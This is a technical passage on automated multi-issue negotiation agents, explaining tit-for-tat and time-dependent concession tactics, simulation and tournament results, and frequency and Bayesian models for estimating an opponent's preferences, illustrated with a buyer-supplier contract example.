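The simplest multi-issue agent measures the opponent's concessions in its own utility and matches them, but it never raises its target when the opponent's offer gets worse. This rule is useful because an offer that is worse for the agent may still be a concession by the opponent. If the supplier goes from medium price, slow delivery and short warranty to high price, slow delivery and long warranty, it gives up 0.4 of its own utility, but the buyer's utility falls from 0.3 to 0.1. Without the rule, the buyer would respond to this large concession by raising its target.

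A tit-for-tat rule that responds to rises in the opponent's offers but ignores falls can be exploited. Suppose the supplier alternates between offers worth 0.1 and 0.3 to the buyer. If the buyer compares each offer with the previous one, it lowers its target by 0.2 each time the better offer returns, although the supplier has offered nothing new. The plain formula avoids this because the falls cancel the rises. A rule that ignores falls can avoid it by comparing each new offer with the best one so far. The buyer then concedes once for the offer worth 0.3, and again only when the supplier makes an offer worth more than that.

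NegMAS, a Python library for automated negotiation, includes a ready-made agent of this type called *NaiveTitForTatNegotiator*. It doesn't learn a model of the opponent's preferences, and it treats any rise in its own utility as an equal concession by the opponent. The documentation notes that this assumes a zero-sum negotiation, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. In the example contract, the agent would therefore count the supplier's 0.25 concession on warranty as 0.05. When several deals are worth the same to the agent, it also can't tell which the supplier would prefer, because in a zero-sum negotiation they would all be worth the same to the supplier too.

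The programmer can adjust its behaviour with a few settings:

- Kindness is 0 in standard tit-for-tat. NegMAS's *KindConcessionRecommender*, the component that sets the size of each concession, defines it as a share of the utility range that the agent concedes on every turn regardless of what the opponent does. A negative value makes the agent concede more slowly.
- Punishment raises the agent's minimum demand when the opponent retreats. It is off by default in the complete agent but on by default in the component.
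- The initial concession is the amount the agent gives up at the start. The default is the smallest concession available, which for the buyer in the example contract means going from 1 to 0.95.
- A stochastic option makes the agent pick its offers at random from those above its current target.

With kindness at 0.02, a buyer facing a hardliner concedes from 1 to 0.3 in 35 turns. Against such an opponent, it is a linear time-dependent agent with a different parameter. Kindness therefore prevents some failed sessions but removes the protection that tit-for-tat is supposed to provide. With punishment off, the agent also appears vulnerable to the alternating-offers trick, because it compares each offer with the one before.

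### The Nice Tit for Tat agent

Baarslag and colleagues built a more elaborate agent, Nice Tit for Tat, for the 2011 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, where it reached the final. It uses a Bayesian model that assigns probabilities to the opponent's possible utility functions and updates them after each offer.

A first version of the agent might measure the opponent's concession in the agent's own utility, concede the same amount, and use the opponent model to pick the offer at that level that the opponent would like most. The designers rejected this as far too nice. If the opponent starts with an offer worth 0 to the agent and improves it to 0.5, the agent lowers its demand from 1 to 0.5 and would settle there. Many negotiations have deals much better than that for both sides. In the example contract, the Nash bargaining solution gives the buyer 0.75 and the supplier 0.65.

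Their agent therefore estimates where the Nash solution is and matches the opponent's progress towards it. If the opponent has come 70% of the way, the agent makes an offer that is 30% short of the Nash solution from its own side. For a buyer that opens at 1 against a supplier that opens with an offer worth 0, the steps can be written as

progress = value of the supplier's offer to the buyer / buyer's utility at the Nash solution

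target = 1 − progress × (1 − buyer's utility at the Nash solution)

Suppose the supplier's latest offer is worth 0.525 to the buyer. Progress is 0.525/0.75, or 70%, and the target is 1 − 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.825. If the model is accurate, the buyer uses it to choose, from the deals that meet this target, low price, fast delivery and short warranty, which is worth 0.9 to the buyer and 0.5 to the supplier. A buyer that matched the raw amounts would have cut its target to 0.475.

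This cures the excessive niceness, but the supplier's concessions still count only for what they bring the buyer. The supplier's first improvement to the warranty illustrates how much the choice of measure matters:

| Measure of the supplier's concession | Size | Buyer's next target |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's gain | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Progress to the Nash solution, in the buyer's utility | 7% | 0.98 |
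| Progress to the Nash solution, in the supplier's utility | 71% | 0.82 |
| Supplier's sacrifice | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Nice Tit for Tat uses the second of these measures and would barely respond. The model instead helps the agent make concessions that are worth more to the supplier, so a supplier that also plays tit-for-tat has more to reciprocate.

The agent also uses the model to estimate the Nash solution. Suppose the model wrongly gives the supplier the same weights as the buyer. Every deal's utilities would then appear to add up to 1, and the Nash solution would appear to give each side 0.5. When the supplier makes an offer worth 0.3 to the buyer, the agent calculates that the supplier has come 60% of the way to the Nash solution and lowers its own target to 0.7. With the correct weights, the same offer is 40% of the way and the target is 0.9. An agent that learns slowly is therefore likely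 to concede too much early on, when its model is least accurate.

Nice Tit for Tat decides when to accept an offer using the combined rule that did best in Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker's tests of acceptance conditions.

The tournament also exposed a weakness that better estimates would not remove. According to Baarslag and colleagues, theirs was the only agent in the tournament that matched its opponent's behaviour. It was tough with tough opponents but generous to those that conceded easily, so it didn't exploit them enough to reach the top of the ranking. An opponent on a Conceder curve would have conceded anyway. Lee and Chang likewise see no need to be friendly first towards time-dependent agents in general.

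### Standstill and the late rush

If two tit-for-tat agents both repeat their opening offers, then under the formulas they will keep repeating them, each waiting for the other to move. An agent can avoid this by making a small concession at the start, which NegMAS guarantees by default, or by adding a random amount to each move.

A first concession may not be enough. Suppose the example contract allows concessions of any size. The supplier gives up 0.25 on warranty, and the buyer gains 0.05. The buyer then gives up 0.05 by accepting a higher price, and the supplier gains about 0.017. The supplier gives up that amount on warranty, and the buyer gains about 0.003. Each exchange is a fifteenth the size of the one before. The talks stall with the buyer demanding about 0.95 and the supplier about 0.73, although both have matched every gain with an equal concession.

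The result reverses if each side concedes on the issue that matters little to it and a lot to the other. When the supplier gives up 0.01 on price, the buyer gains 0.03. The buyer then gives back 0.03 on warranty and the supplier gains 0.15, so each exchange is fifteen times as large as the last until they reach a deal. Knowing the opponent's preferences can therefore affect whether two tit-for-tat agents agree, as well as how good their deal is.

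Lee and Chang found that standstill is common in simulation. They ran every pair of tactics through 26,244 two-issue negotiations with a limit of 200 rounds. When both sides used the absolute formula on their own utilities, only 58.4% of sessions ended in a deal, compared with practically all sessions when at least one side used a time-dependent tactic. Lee and Chang suggest that the agents failed to recognise sincere concessions and retaliated against each other. The shrinking exchanges described above would produce the same result without retaliation.

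A Boulware opponent causes a different problem, because it gives a tit-for-tat agent almost no concessions to copy until the end. For example, suppose a seller with a range of 150 to 300 and β = 0.2 has ten rounds to negotiate with a buyer that opens at 100, will pay up to 250 and matches the absolute size of each concession. After seven rounds the seller is at 275 and the buyer at 125. The seller drops to 251 and then 211, and the buyer follows to 149 and 189. In round 10 the seller is due to offer 150, so it accepts 189. The buyer does well, but if a slow computation or a lost message had used up that last turn, the session would have failed, even though both sides would have accepted any price between 150 and 250. A lag of 2 would make things worse, because the buyer would copy each late drop a round later.

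The usual fix for both standstill and the late rush is to mix in a time-dependent tactic. Lee and Chang give an example in which the agent's target is 30% absolute tit-for-tat and 70% Boulware. Against a hardliner, the tit-for-tat part repeats the agent's last target, so the agent concedes slightly later than it would with Boulware alone. With β = 0.2, a reservation value of 0.3 and ten rounds, it still demands 0.41 in the last round, when a pure Boulware agent would accept 0.3. Faratin and colleagues allow the weights to change during the session. If the agent shifts all the weight to Boulware before the final round, it reaches its reservation value in time.

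Misread moves are harder to fix. Ignoring retreats limits the damage when an opponent's concession looks like a retreat, but it doesn't help the agent recognise when the opponent has made a large sacrifice that brings the agent only a small gain. The MiCRO strategy avoids measuring concessions by responding to the number of different offers the opponent has made, regardless of their value. Lee and Chang recommend predicting the opponent's preferences so that an agent can choose concessions the opponent will notice.

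## How the two tactics perform when neither side learns

A preference model is worth building only if it improves on the results the two tactics get without one. Those results depend heavily on the opponent, which is easiest to see in a negotiation over price alone.

### A bargain over price alone

Prices run from 0, the buyer's ideal, to 1, the seller's, and both sides would accept any price in that range. Each side opens at its own ideal (κ = 0) and reaches the other's at the deadline, t = 1. A time-dependent buyer then offers t^(1/β), a time-dependent seller asks 1 − t^(1/β), and they settle where the two curves cross.

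If the buyer and seller both use Boulware with β = 0.2, the buyer offers t⁵ and the seller asks 1 − t⁵, so they settle at a price of 0.5 when t = 0.87. A linear seller asks 1 − t, so the same buyer settles at about 0.25 when t = 0.755. Against a Conceder seller with β = 2, the buyer pays about 0.16 at t = 0.70.

An absolute tit-for-tat buyer raises its offer by the same amount that the seller lowers its price. If we ignore the one-move lag, the buyer offers 0.3 when the seller has come down by 0.3, so they meet at 0.5 whatever curve the seller follows. The table gives the buyer's share (1 minus the price) and the time of the deal.

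| Buyer | Boulware seller | Linear seller | Conceder seller | Tit-for-tat seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulware | 0.50 at 0.87 | 0.75 at 0.755 | 0.84 at 0.70 | 0.50 at 0.87 |
| Linear | 0.25 at 0.755 | 0.50 at 0.50 | 0.62 at 0.38 | 0.50 at 0.50 |
| Conceder | 0.16 at 0.70 | 0.38 at 0.38 | 0.50 at 0.25 | 0.50 at 0.25 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.50 at 0.87 | 0.50 at 0.50 | 0.50 at 0.25 | none |

Tit-for-tat is hard to exploit because a seller gains nothing from it by holding out. It also doesn't exploit its opponents, so against a Conceder it passes up the extra 0.34 that a Boulware buyer would have gained. Two pure tit-for-tat agents may never move from their opening offers.

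Tit-for-tat finishes sooner than Boulware against sellers that concede early, which matters if a deal loses value over time. With a discount factor of 0.5, the Boulware buyer's deal with the Conceder is still worth more, at about 0.51 compared with about 0.42 for the tit-for-tat buyer. Tit-for-tat does better only when the discount factor is below about 0.32.

A preference model of the kind described so far can't improve any of these results, because the two shares add up to 1 at every price and there is no trade-off between issues to find. An agent could still gain by learning the lowest price the seller will take or how fast the seller is conceding, but this kind of model doesn't estimate either.

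### Steep curves and short deadlines

The 1998 experiments by Faratin and colleagues also covered only price, with one buyer and one seller. They generated 200 random environments for each main comparison, varying the two sides' price ranges and private deadlines but always leaving some price that both would accept. In every environment, they matched nine families of tactics against one another. Three were Boulware, linear and Conceder, and three were the tit-for-tat formulas. The other three conceded more as the number of messages grew. One behaved much like Conceder, and the other two were closer to the linear tactic. A session without a deal scored 0.

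Faratin and colleagues found that when deadlines were long, the linear-type tactics earned the most, followed closely by tit-for-tat, then Boulware, and finally the Conceder types. They had expected Boulware to come first. Boulware agents earned a lot from the deals they made, but they made markedly fewer deals than the others.

The price bargain above has no such failures because time runs continuously and β = 0.2 is fairly gentle. Faratin and colleagues used exponential curves for Boulware and described the resulting agents as very rigid. For example, with κ = 0.1, β = 0.02 and a deadline of 60 ticks, an agent on such a curve has moved only from 10% of its range to 12% by tick 59. It would concede the rest at tick 60, but it may not have a turn then because agents alternate.

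Short deadlines reduced the number of deals and the average utility for most tactics. Conceders now did better than Boulware, though linear concession still did best. Tit-for-tat never beat the best tactic in the population, but it ranked steadily at roughly third or fourth, which led Faratin and colleagues to call it robust.

They also compared each tactic with simply having both sides reveal their true reservation prices and split the difference. The linear types did better than this, and the Conceder types did worst. In a bargain over price, one side can beat an even split only if the other gets less than half, so the linear agents did well partly because they faced opponents that conceded more readily.

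The opening offer involved a similar trade-off between the number of deals and their quality. With long deadlines, a seller that opened near the top of its range earned more than one that opened near the bottom. A Boulware seller that opened high made fewer but better deals, while one that opened low made almost as many deals as sellers using the other tactics, but at worse prices.

### When talking costs something

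Faratin and colleagues taxed each message in one of their measures. Boulware sessions used the most messages, and Boulware scored higher than the Conceder before the tax but lower after it.

In *Determining Successful Negotiation Strategies*, Matos, Sierra and Jennings included a message charge in the contest. They used a genetic algorithm, which copies successful agents into the next generation, recombines their settings and occasionally changes one at random. A population of 100 buyers negotiated with 100 sellers over three issues for up to 100 generations. In each experiment, each side used a single family of tactics, and the settings within that family evolved.

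An agent's score was the value of its deal, minus the value of the deal at which both sides score equally, minus the message charge. A score of 0 would therefore mean getting the equal deal with no charge. The buyers' averages across all types of seller were:

| Buyers' tactic | Short deadlines | Long deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Boulware | −0.33 | −0.66 |
| Conceder | −0.26 | −0.41 |
| Concession by message count | −0.05 | −0.36 |
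| Relative tit-for-tat | −0.26 | −0.42 |
| Random absolute tit-for-tat | −0.23 | −0.42 |
| Averaged tit-for-tat | −0.29 | −0.43 |

Among both buyers and sellers, Boulware did worst and concession by message count did best. The message-count agents held firm early and conceded more as a session went on, so they won concessions and lost fewer deals.

The short-deadline scores are weak evidence of how tit-for-tat itself performs. Those populations evolved longer and longer lags, until the lag exceeded the length of almost every session. The agents then had no earlier move to copy and fell back on a default time-dependent curve, which was tougher than a Conceder's. With long deadlines, the agents had time to imitate and scored about as well as Conceders.

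Matos and colleagues report that only Boulware and message-count agents exploited tit-for-tat agents. With long deadlines, Boulware buyers scored −0.63 against random absolute tit-for-tat sellers, which scored −1.05. With short deadlines, Boulware's advantage depended on which side used it. Boulware buyers scored −0.24 and the same type of seller scored −0.52, but Boulware sellers scored −0.38 and tit-for-tat buyers scored −0.29.

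Conceders that faced Boulware or message-count opponents became tougher by evolving lower values of β. In a further experiment where agents could blend all six tactics, the populations settled on fairly even blends, giving the Conceder the most weight on each issue and Boulware the least. Blended buyers averaged −0.26 with short deadlines and −0.27 with long ones, whereas pure Conceders dropped from −0.26 to −0.41.

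These negotiations had three issues, but each agent applied its tactics to one issue at a time. The experiments therefore measure when agents concede, as the price-only experiments do, not how well they find trade-offs.

### Two issues and no model

Lee and Chang let their agents trade one issue against another. Their simulations covered every combination of issue weights from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, along with straight, convex and concave value functions. The two sides always wanted opposite things on each issue. With six tactics on each side, this came to 944,784 sessions.

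Lee and Chang averaged utility over completed deals only. The third column below uses their agreement rates to count failed sessions as 0. The fourth column gives the average distance from the efficient deal that is worth the same to both sides. A smaller distance means a fairer or more efficient result.

| First agent's tactic | Utility, deals only | Utility, failures as 0 | Distance from fair, efficient deal | Rounds to a deal |
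|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulware | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.305 | 151 |
| Absolute tit-for-tat | 0.679 | 0.601 | 0.232 | 68 |
| Linear | 0.599 | 0.599 | 0.254 | 82 |
| Relative tit-for-tat | 0.589 | 0.535 | 0.214 | 54 |
| Conceder | 0.524 | 0.524 | 0.247 | 58 |
| Averaged tit-for-tat | 0.477 | 0.465 | 0.253 | 42 |

Boulware earned the most utility but took the longest and produced the most lopsided deals. Lee and Chang preferred absolute tit-for-tat on value, efficiency and equality together, since it came second on both utility and distance. Their preference depends on excluding failed negotiations. When those are included, absolute tit-for-tat earns about the same utility as plain linear concession.

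The results also help explain why Boulware came last in the evolutionary study and first here. Lee and Chang did not penalize long sessions. A penalty of just 0.0003 of utility per round would cancel Boulware's lead over absolute tit-for-tat among completed deals.

When the two met, tit-for-tat earned 0.727 and Boulware 0.498, whereas the price-only bargain would suggest about 0.5 each. Tit-for-tat probably did better because it counts only what it gains, so a Boulware agent that concedes on the wrong issues gets little in return. Against a Conceder, tit-for-tat earned 0.718 and Boulware 0.887.

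Agents using the same tactic generally reached more equal deals. Two Boulware agents averaged a utility of about 0.62 each, and their deals were 0.127 from the fair, efficient point. Moving their deals to that point would add, on average, at most about 0.09 to each side's utility (0.127 divided by √2). This is roughly the most a perfect preference model could add for both sides equally in these small, two-issue negotiations.

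Two absolute tit-for-tat agents had more to gain. When they reached a deal, each averaged a utility of about 0.63, and better deals could have added at most 0.12. Counting their many failed sessions as 0 lowers the average to 0.37, so they would gain more from reaching deals more often than from improving the deals they already make.

### Who else is in the market

All these averages use a fixed share of each type of opponent, but the shares may vary in a real market. Brue, Shymanski and colleagues (2023) varied the mix in *Relative Performance of Bilateral Multiattribute Negotiation Strategies in Open Markets*. They simulated markets of Hardliners, Boulware agents, Conceders and MiCRO agents. MiCRO, their version of tit-for-tat, answers each new offer with the smallest possible concession. The exponents averaged 0.2 for Boulware agents and 3 for Conceders.

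Each market consisted of 3,000 negotiations, usually with between 200 and 10,000 possible deals and enough time for about 500 rounds. The four types of agent were equally common in one market, while in each of the others one type made up 55% of the agents and the other three made up 15% each. Boulware had the highest average utility in all five markets, although its lead over MiCRO was not statistically significant in the market where most agents were Boulware.

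Brue and colleagues then ran 100 negotiations for every pairing of types and used the averages to calculate results for other mixes. They asked what would happen if agents that did badly left the market and more successful types replaced them. The two outcomes that looked stable were a market of about 67% Boulware agents and 33% Hardliners, and a market of MiCRO agents alone.

Hardliners do well when there are many Boulware agents, because Boulware agents give in to them at the deadline. As Hardliners become more common, they more often meet each other and get nothing. A Boulware agent that gives in to a Hardliner can still get something, because the simulated preferences were random and one side's favourite deal could have some value to the other. In the price-only bargain, a Hardliner's demand would leave the Boulware agent with 0.

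MiCRO did better than Boulware when those were the only two types, consistent with tit-for-tat's advantage over Boulware in Lee and Chang's simulations. It did badly once Hardliners joined, because it stops conceding when they don't concede. An agent entering an unfamiliar market therefore has more reason to use Boulware than MiCRO, unless it expects to meet mostly MiCRO agents. Conceders never came to dominate any mix, but the average utility of all agents rose as the number of Conceders increased.

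Boulware and Conceder agents also earned less in domains with 10,000 to 30,000 deals than in smaller ones, while Hardliners and MiCRO agents showed no significant change. Brue and colleagues suggest that deals good for both sides are rarer or more spread out in large domains, so an agent that can't tell which proposals its partner would like is more likely to miss those deals.

The markets included no learning agents because traders in a large, open market seldom meet the same partner twice. This makes it hard to model a partner over several sessions, but an agent can still learn from the offers it receives within a single session.

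## Estimating the opponent's preferences from its offers

A supplier's offers carry information about its preferences because it usually concedes first on what it values least. But the buyer isn't told how much the supplier values each offer, so it has to assume something about how the supplier chooses them. A frequency model assumes that the supplier keeps offering the values it likes and rarely changes the issues it cares about. A Bayesian model assumes a concession curve and assigns higher probability to the utility functions under which the supplier's offers would follow that curve.

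A negotiator may have few offers to learn from. Hindriks and Tykhonov, in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, expect about 5 to 30 moves before an agreement. But programs can exchange thousands of offers in under a minute, according to *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2015). Even a rough estimate is often enough. A buyer that knows only the order in which the supplier ranks the issues can find most of the useful trades.

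### Counting values and changes

The most widely used frequency model comes from a competition agent called HardHeaded. The model estimates the issue weights and the value scores separately (Tunali, Aydogan and Sanchez-Anguix, 2017, *Rethinking Frequency Opponent Modeling in Automated Negotiation*).

All issues start with the same weight. When a new offer arrives, the model compares it with the previous one and raises the weight of every issue whose value stayed the same. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1. It scores each value by dividing the number of times that value has appeared by the count of the most frequent value on the same issue.

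Suppose the supplier in the example contract offers deals in its own order of preference. The table shows six offers and the buyer's estimate of the supplier's weights after each. Tunali and colleagues don't state the size of the raise, so the calculation uses 0.1.

| Offer | Price | Delivery | Warranty | Supplier's utility | Price weight | Delivery weight | Warranty weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
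| 1 | high | slow | short | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | medium | slow | short | 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 3 | high | medium | short | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 4 | low | slow | short | 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| 5 | medium | medium | short | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 6 | high | fast | short | 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.56 |

In the second offer, delivery and warranty are unchanged, so their weights each rise from 0.33 to 0.43. The weights now total 1.2, and dividing by that total gives 0.36 each for delivery and warranty and 0.28 for price. After that, only the warranty stays the same from one offer to the next.

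The final weights are close to the supplier's true weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, but this is partly luck. With a raise of 0.2 instead of 0.1, the same offers would give 0.11, 0.18 and 0.70. The order of the issues is correct either way.

The value scores are less accurate. A high price appears three times, a medium price twice and a low price once, which gives scores of 1, 0.67 and 0.33, compared with true scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. Delivery has the same counts and therefore the same scores. Every offer includes a short warranty, so medium and long warranties both score 0, although the supplier would much rather give a medium one than a long one.

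The first section listed four deals worth between 0.7 and 0.8 to the buyer. The model rates them for the supplier as follows.

| Deal | Estimated utility for supplier | True utility for supplier |
|---|---|---|
| low, medium, short | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| low, slow, long | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| low, medium, medium | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| medium, fast, long | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The model correctly ranks the Nash bargaining solution first, but it reverses the second and third deals because it can't distinguish a medium warranty from a long one.

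### Other ways to count

HardHeaded's weights depend on the order in which the offers arrive. Suppose the supplier sends the same six offers, but starts with all three that have a high price, then sends the two with a medium price and the one with a low price. If delivery goes from slow to medium to fast, then back to medium and slow, the price stays the same between consecutive offers three times and delivery only once. The model then wrongly ranks price above delivery. A supplier that picks at random from the deals it would accept could easily produce such a sequence.

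The model in Agent Smith, another competition entrant, avoids this problem. As Tunali and colleagues explain, it bases each issue's weight on how often that issue's most common value appears in the opponent's offers. In the six offers, the most common price and the most common delivery each appear half the time, and a short warranty appears every time. Rescaling 0.5, 0.5 and 1 gives weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, regardless of the order of the offers. The warranty's weight is correct, but the model can't show whether price or delivery matters more to the opponent.

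A third entrant, N.A.S.H., treats the values in the first offer as the opponent's favourites and counts how often they reappear in later offers. For these six offers, this gives the same weights as Smith's method. CUHKAgent uses no issue weights and relies on the value counts.

The agent in *ChargingBoul* also updates a frequency model with every offer, though the paper gives no formula for it. The agent uses the model mainly for its late concession, when it sends back the best offer it has received only if the predicted utility for the opponent is below 0.6. This use needs more accurate estimates than choosing among deals does. The buyer in the example picks the right deal even though the model rates it at 0.79 instead of 0.65, but an error of that size could put a deal on the wrong side of a fixed threshold.

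All these models assume that a negotiator offers its preferred values more often. A supplier that negotiates well can violate this assumption. Suppose the supplier knows the buyer's preferences and concedes along the Pareto frontier, lowering the price from high to medium to low and then, with the price still low, speeding up delivery. A low price appears in two of the four offers and the other two prices in one each, so the buyer's model wrongly estimates that the supplier prefers low prices.

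### Weighing possible utility functions

A Bayesian model starts with a list of hypotheses about the opponent's utility function and updates the probability of each after every offer. Hindriks and Tykhonov use two simplifications to keep the list finite.

For the weights, they consider only the possible rankings of the issues. The least important of n issues gets rank 1 and the most important gets rank n, and each rank r becomes a weight:

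weight = 2r / (n(n + 1))

With three issues, the weights are 0.167, 0.333 and 0.5, and there are six rankings, one of which nearly matches the supplier's true weights.

For the value scores, they assume that the opponent's score on each issue rises steadily along the scale, falls steadily, or peaks at some value in between and falls off in a straight line on both sides. An average of several of these shapes can approximate a more complicated one. With three values per issue, there are three possible shapes, so the example contract has 6 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 162 hypotheses.

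To judge how well an offer fits a hypothesis, the model needs to know roughly how much the opponent was demanding when it sent the offer. Hindriks and Tykhonov assume that the opponent opens with its best deal and then lowers its target in a straight line:

assumed target = 1 − 0.05t

where t counts the opponent's offers from 0. This line reaches 0 after 20 rounds, so a longer session needs a gentler slope. The likelihood of an offer under a hypothesis follows a bell curve:

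likelihood ∝ exp(−(assumed target − offer's utility under the hypothesis)² / 2σ²)

The likelihood is highest when the two utilities agree and falls as the gap between them grows. The spread σ reflects how much the agent trusts the assumed curve. To complete the update, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's probability by its likelihood, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the buyer already knows that the supplier wants a high price, slow delivery and a short warranty. The buyer is unsure only how the supplier ranks these three issues by importance, and gives each of the six possible rankings a probability of one sixth. The supplier's opening offer doesn't change these probabilities, because it is worth 1 to the supplier under every ranking. An opponent's first offer can show which values the opponent likes best, but not how much weight it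 gives each issue.

Now take the fourth offer in the earlier table, with a low price, slow delivery and a short warranty. Considered on its own, it is worth 1 minus the price weight to the supplier. The assumed target at t = 3 is 0.85. With σ at 0.1, the update is:

| Price's place in the supplier's ranking | Price weight | Offer's utility | Gap | Relative likelihood | Probability before | Probability after |
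|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| last | 0.167 | 0.833 | 0.017 | 0.986 | 33% | 84% |
| second | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.183 | 0.186 | 33% | 16% |
| first | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.002 | 33% | 0.2% |

Each row covers two rankings. The supplier dropped all the way to a low price when it still had little reason to concede, so it probably doesn't care much about price.

After all six offers, the update gives the correct ranking a probability of 88%. To predict what a deal is worth to the supplier, the buyer averages over the hypotheses, weighting each by its probability. The average weights are 0.19 for price, 0.32 for delivery and 0.50 for warranty, even closer to the true weights than the frequency model's estimate. But this supplier's preferences are easy to estimate, because it concedes at nearly the rate the model assumes and its true weights nearly match one of the hypotheses.

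If the probabilities hardly change during a session, the agent can detect that it isn't learning. Hindriks and Tykhonov suggest that it could then switch to a Boulware tactic and wait for the erratic opponent to make an acceptable offer.

### Keeping the calculation manageable

With n issues and m possible shapes per issue, there are n! × mⁿ hypotheses, or about 35 trillion for ten issues with five shapes each. Hindriks and Tykhonov therefore propose a scalable version that learns each weight and each shape separately. If each issue has 11 possible weights (0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1) and five possible shapes, ten issues need 160 hypotheses.

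To update one issue's weight, the model holds the other weights at their current average estimates. Suppose the buyer starts with an average weight of a third on each issue and receives the same low-price offer, for which the assumed target is 0.85. Warranty contributes a third and price contributes nothing, so delivery must contribute about 0.52 to reach the target. Delivery weights near 0.5 therefore become more likely, and the same happens for warranty. The offer can't directly change the estimate for price, because a low price is worth 0 to the supplier under any weight, so price becomes less important only relative to the other two issues.

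The shortcut works only if the estimates for the other issues are reasonably good, which they are not at the start. Hindriks and Tykhonov warn programmers to compute every update from the old estimates before replacing any of them, because otherwise errors in the first issues' estimates would carry over to later ones. In a ten-issue domain with over seven million deals, their scalable agent mostly stayed close to the frontier, but without prior knowledge of the domain it also made some large moves that were worse for both sides.

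Hendrikx's thesis, *Evaluating the Quality of Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiations*, leaves out the full Bayesian model because it was not built for domains with more than 1,000 deals. The thesis compares the computing time of the other models by counting the rounds in sessions with a three-minute deadline.

| Model | Average rounds per session |
|---|---|
| None | 7,352 |
| HardHeaded frequency model | 7,218 |
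| IAMhaggler Bayesian model | 7,004 |
| Scalable Bayesian model | 4,836 |
| Smith frequency model | 4,745 |

HardHeaded's frequency model needs almost no computation because it only counts, but Smith's frequency model needs as much as the Bayesian calculation. IAMhaggler's Bayesian model saves time by skipping repeated offers, but Hendrikx believes this makes it weak against opponents that concede slowly and repeat their offers. The extra computation does no harm when the deadline is a number of rounds rather than a length of time.

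### What a Boulware supplier gives away

A Boulware supplier with a reservation value of 0.3 and β = 0.2 still demands about 0.98 at half time. A buyer that assumes a linear curve with the same reservation value expects it to demand 0.65. In the example contract, no combination of terms is worth between 0.9 and 1 to the supplier, so it repeats its ideal contract until 68% of the time has passed.

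If the buyer already knows which direction the supplier prefers on each issue, it learns nothing from the supplier's repeated offers of its ideal contract, because that contract is worth 1 under every ranking of the issues. The supplier then makes its first concession and offers a medium price, slow delivery and a short warranty. This offer is worth 0.9 to the supplier, but the linear concession curve predicts 0.52. The hypothesis that comes closest to 0.52 is the one in which the drop to a medium price reduces the supplier's utility most. After this single update, the buyer believes with 90% probability that price is the supplier's most important issue, when it is actually the least important.

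Using the right concession curve, with β = 0.2, corrects the direction of the inference. The assumed target at that moment is then 0.90, and the same offer gives a 46% probability that price ranks last and a 16% probability that it ranks first. The evidence is weaker than it appeared under the linear model, because a small concession on one issue is consistent with several rankings.

A larger σ limits the damage but also slows the learning. When σ rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the probability assigned to the false belief that price comes first falls from 90% to 43%. The probability assigned to the correct conclusion from the low-price offer in the earlier table also falls, from 84% to 43%.

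The error can be worse if the buyer doesn't know the supplier's preferred directions. One false hypothesis is that the supplier wants fast delivery and gives delivery a weight of a third. Under this hypothesis, the supplier's ideal contract is worth only 0.67, close to the linear curve's value of 0.65 at half time. One more repeat of the ideal contract then favours the false hypothesis over the true one by about 450 to 1. The earliest repeats favour the true hypothesis, but if offers come at a steady rate, later repeats cancel that evidence by about 48% of the way through the session.

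Repeated offers distort HardHeaded's estimates in a different way, by pulling the weights closer together. When the same offer arrives again, no issue has changed, so the model raises every weight by the same amount and then rescales them, which narrows the gaps. If the supplier had sent its sixth offer ten more times, the estimates of 0.19, 0.25 and 0.56 would have become 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35. Tunali and colleagues observed this drift towards equal weights in their experiments.

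Their own model compares blocks of offers instead of single ones. For each issue, a chi-squared test checks whether the mix of values in the latest block differs from the mix in the previous block by more than chance would explain. The model raises the weights of the unchanged issues only if another issue has changed and the opponent appears to have conceded on it, so a block of pure repeats leaves the weights unchanged. The increase shrinks over time, to 41% of its initial size when 90% of the session has passed, because opponents eventually have to concede on important issues too.

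Repeated offers also distort the value scores. If the supplier had sent its ideal contract 100 extra times before the other five offers, a medium price would score about 0.02 on the plain count. Tunali and colleagues add 1 to every count and raise the result to the power 0.25, which lifts the score to 0.41, near the true 0.5. However, their method also gives a low price 0.37, when its true value is 0.

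Both models were tested in 3,200 sessions, against five opponents in eight domains. The table gives the average rank correlation between the estimated and true issue weights, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

| Opponent | How it bids | HardHeaded model | Block model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boulware | close to a target that falls late | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Conceder | at random above a target that falls early | 0.38 | 0.67 |
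| AgentK | at random above its target | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| IAmHaggler2011 | often repeats the same offers | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| TheNegotiatorReloaded | adjusts its concessions to the other side | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Tunali and colleagues included the Boulware agent as a case that doesn't strictly violate HardHeaded's assumptions, yet HardHeaded's model ranked the issues poorly against it. The model predicted the value of whole deals better than it ranked the issues, with a correlation of 0.78, though the block model reached 0.91. The value counts evidently offset some of the error in the weights.

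### Assuming less about the curve

Chang and Fujita (2023), in *A Scalable Opponent Model Using Bayesian Learning for Automated Bilateral Multi-issue Negotiation*, keep the Bayesian update but replace the assumed curve with the weaker assumption that the opponent tends to concede over time. A hypothesis loses probability if it implies that the latest offer is better for the opponent than the previous one, and the penalty grows with the size of the implied improvement. There is no penalty if the hypothesis implies that the offer is equally good or worse for the opponent.

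In the example, the supplier's first late concession on price no longer misleads the buyer, because it is a concession under every ranking. The supplier's next offer might restore the high price and speed up delivery to medium. This is a concession only if delivery matters more to the supplier than price, so the model correctly lowers the probability of the rankings that put price above delivery. The update is the same whether the supplier makes the move at 10% or 90% of the session.

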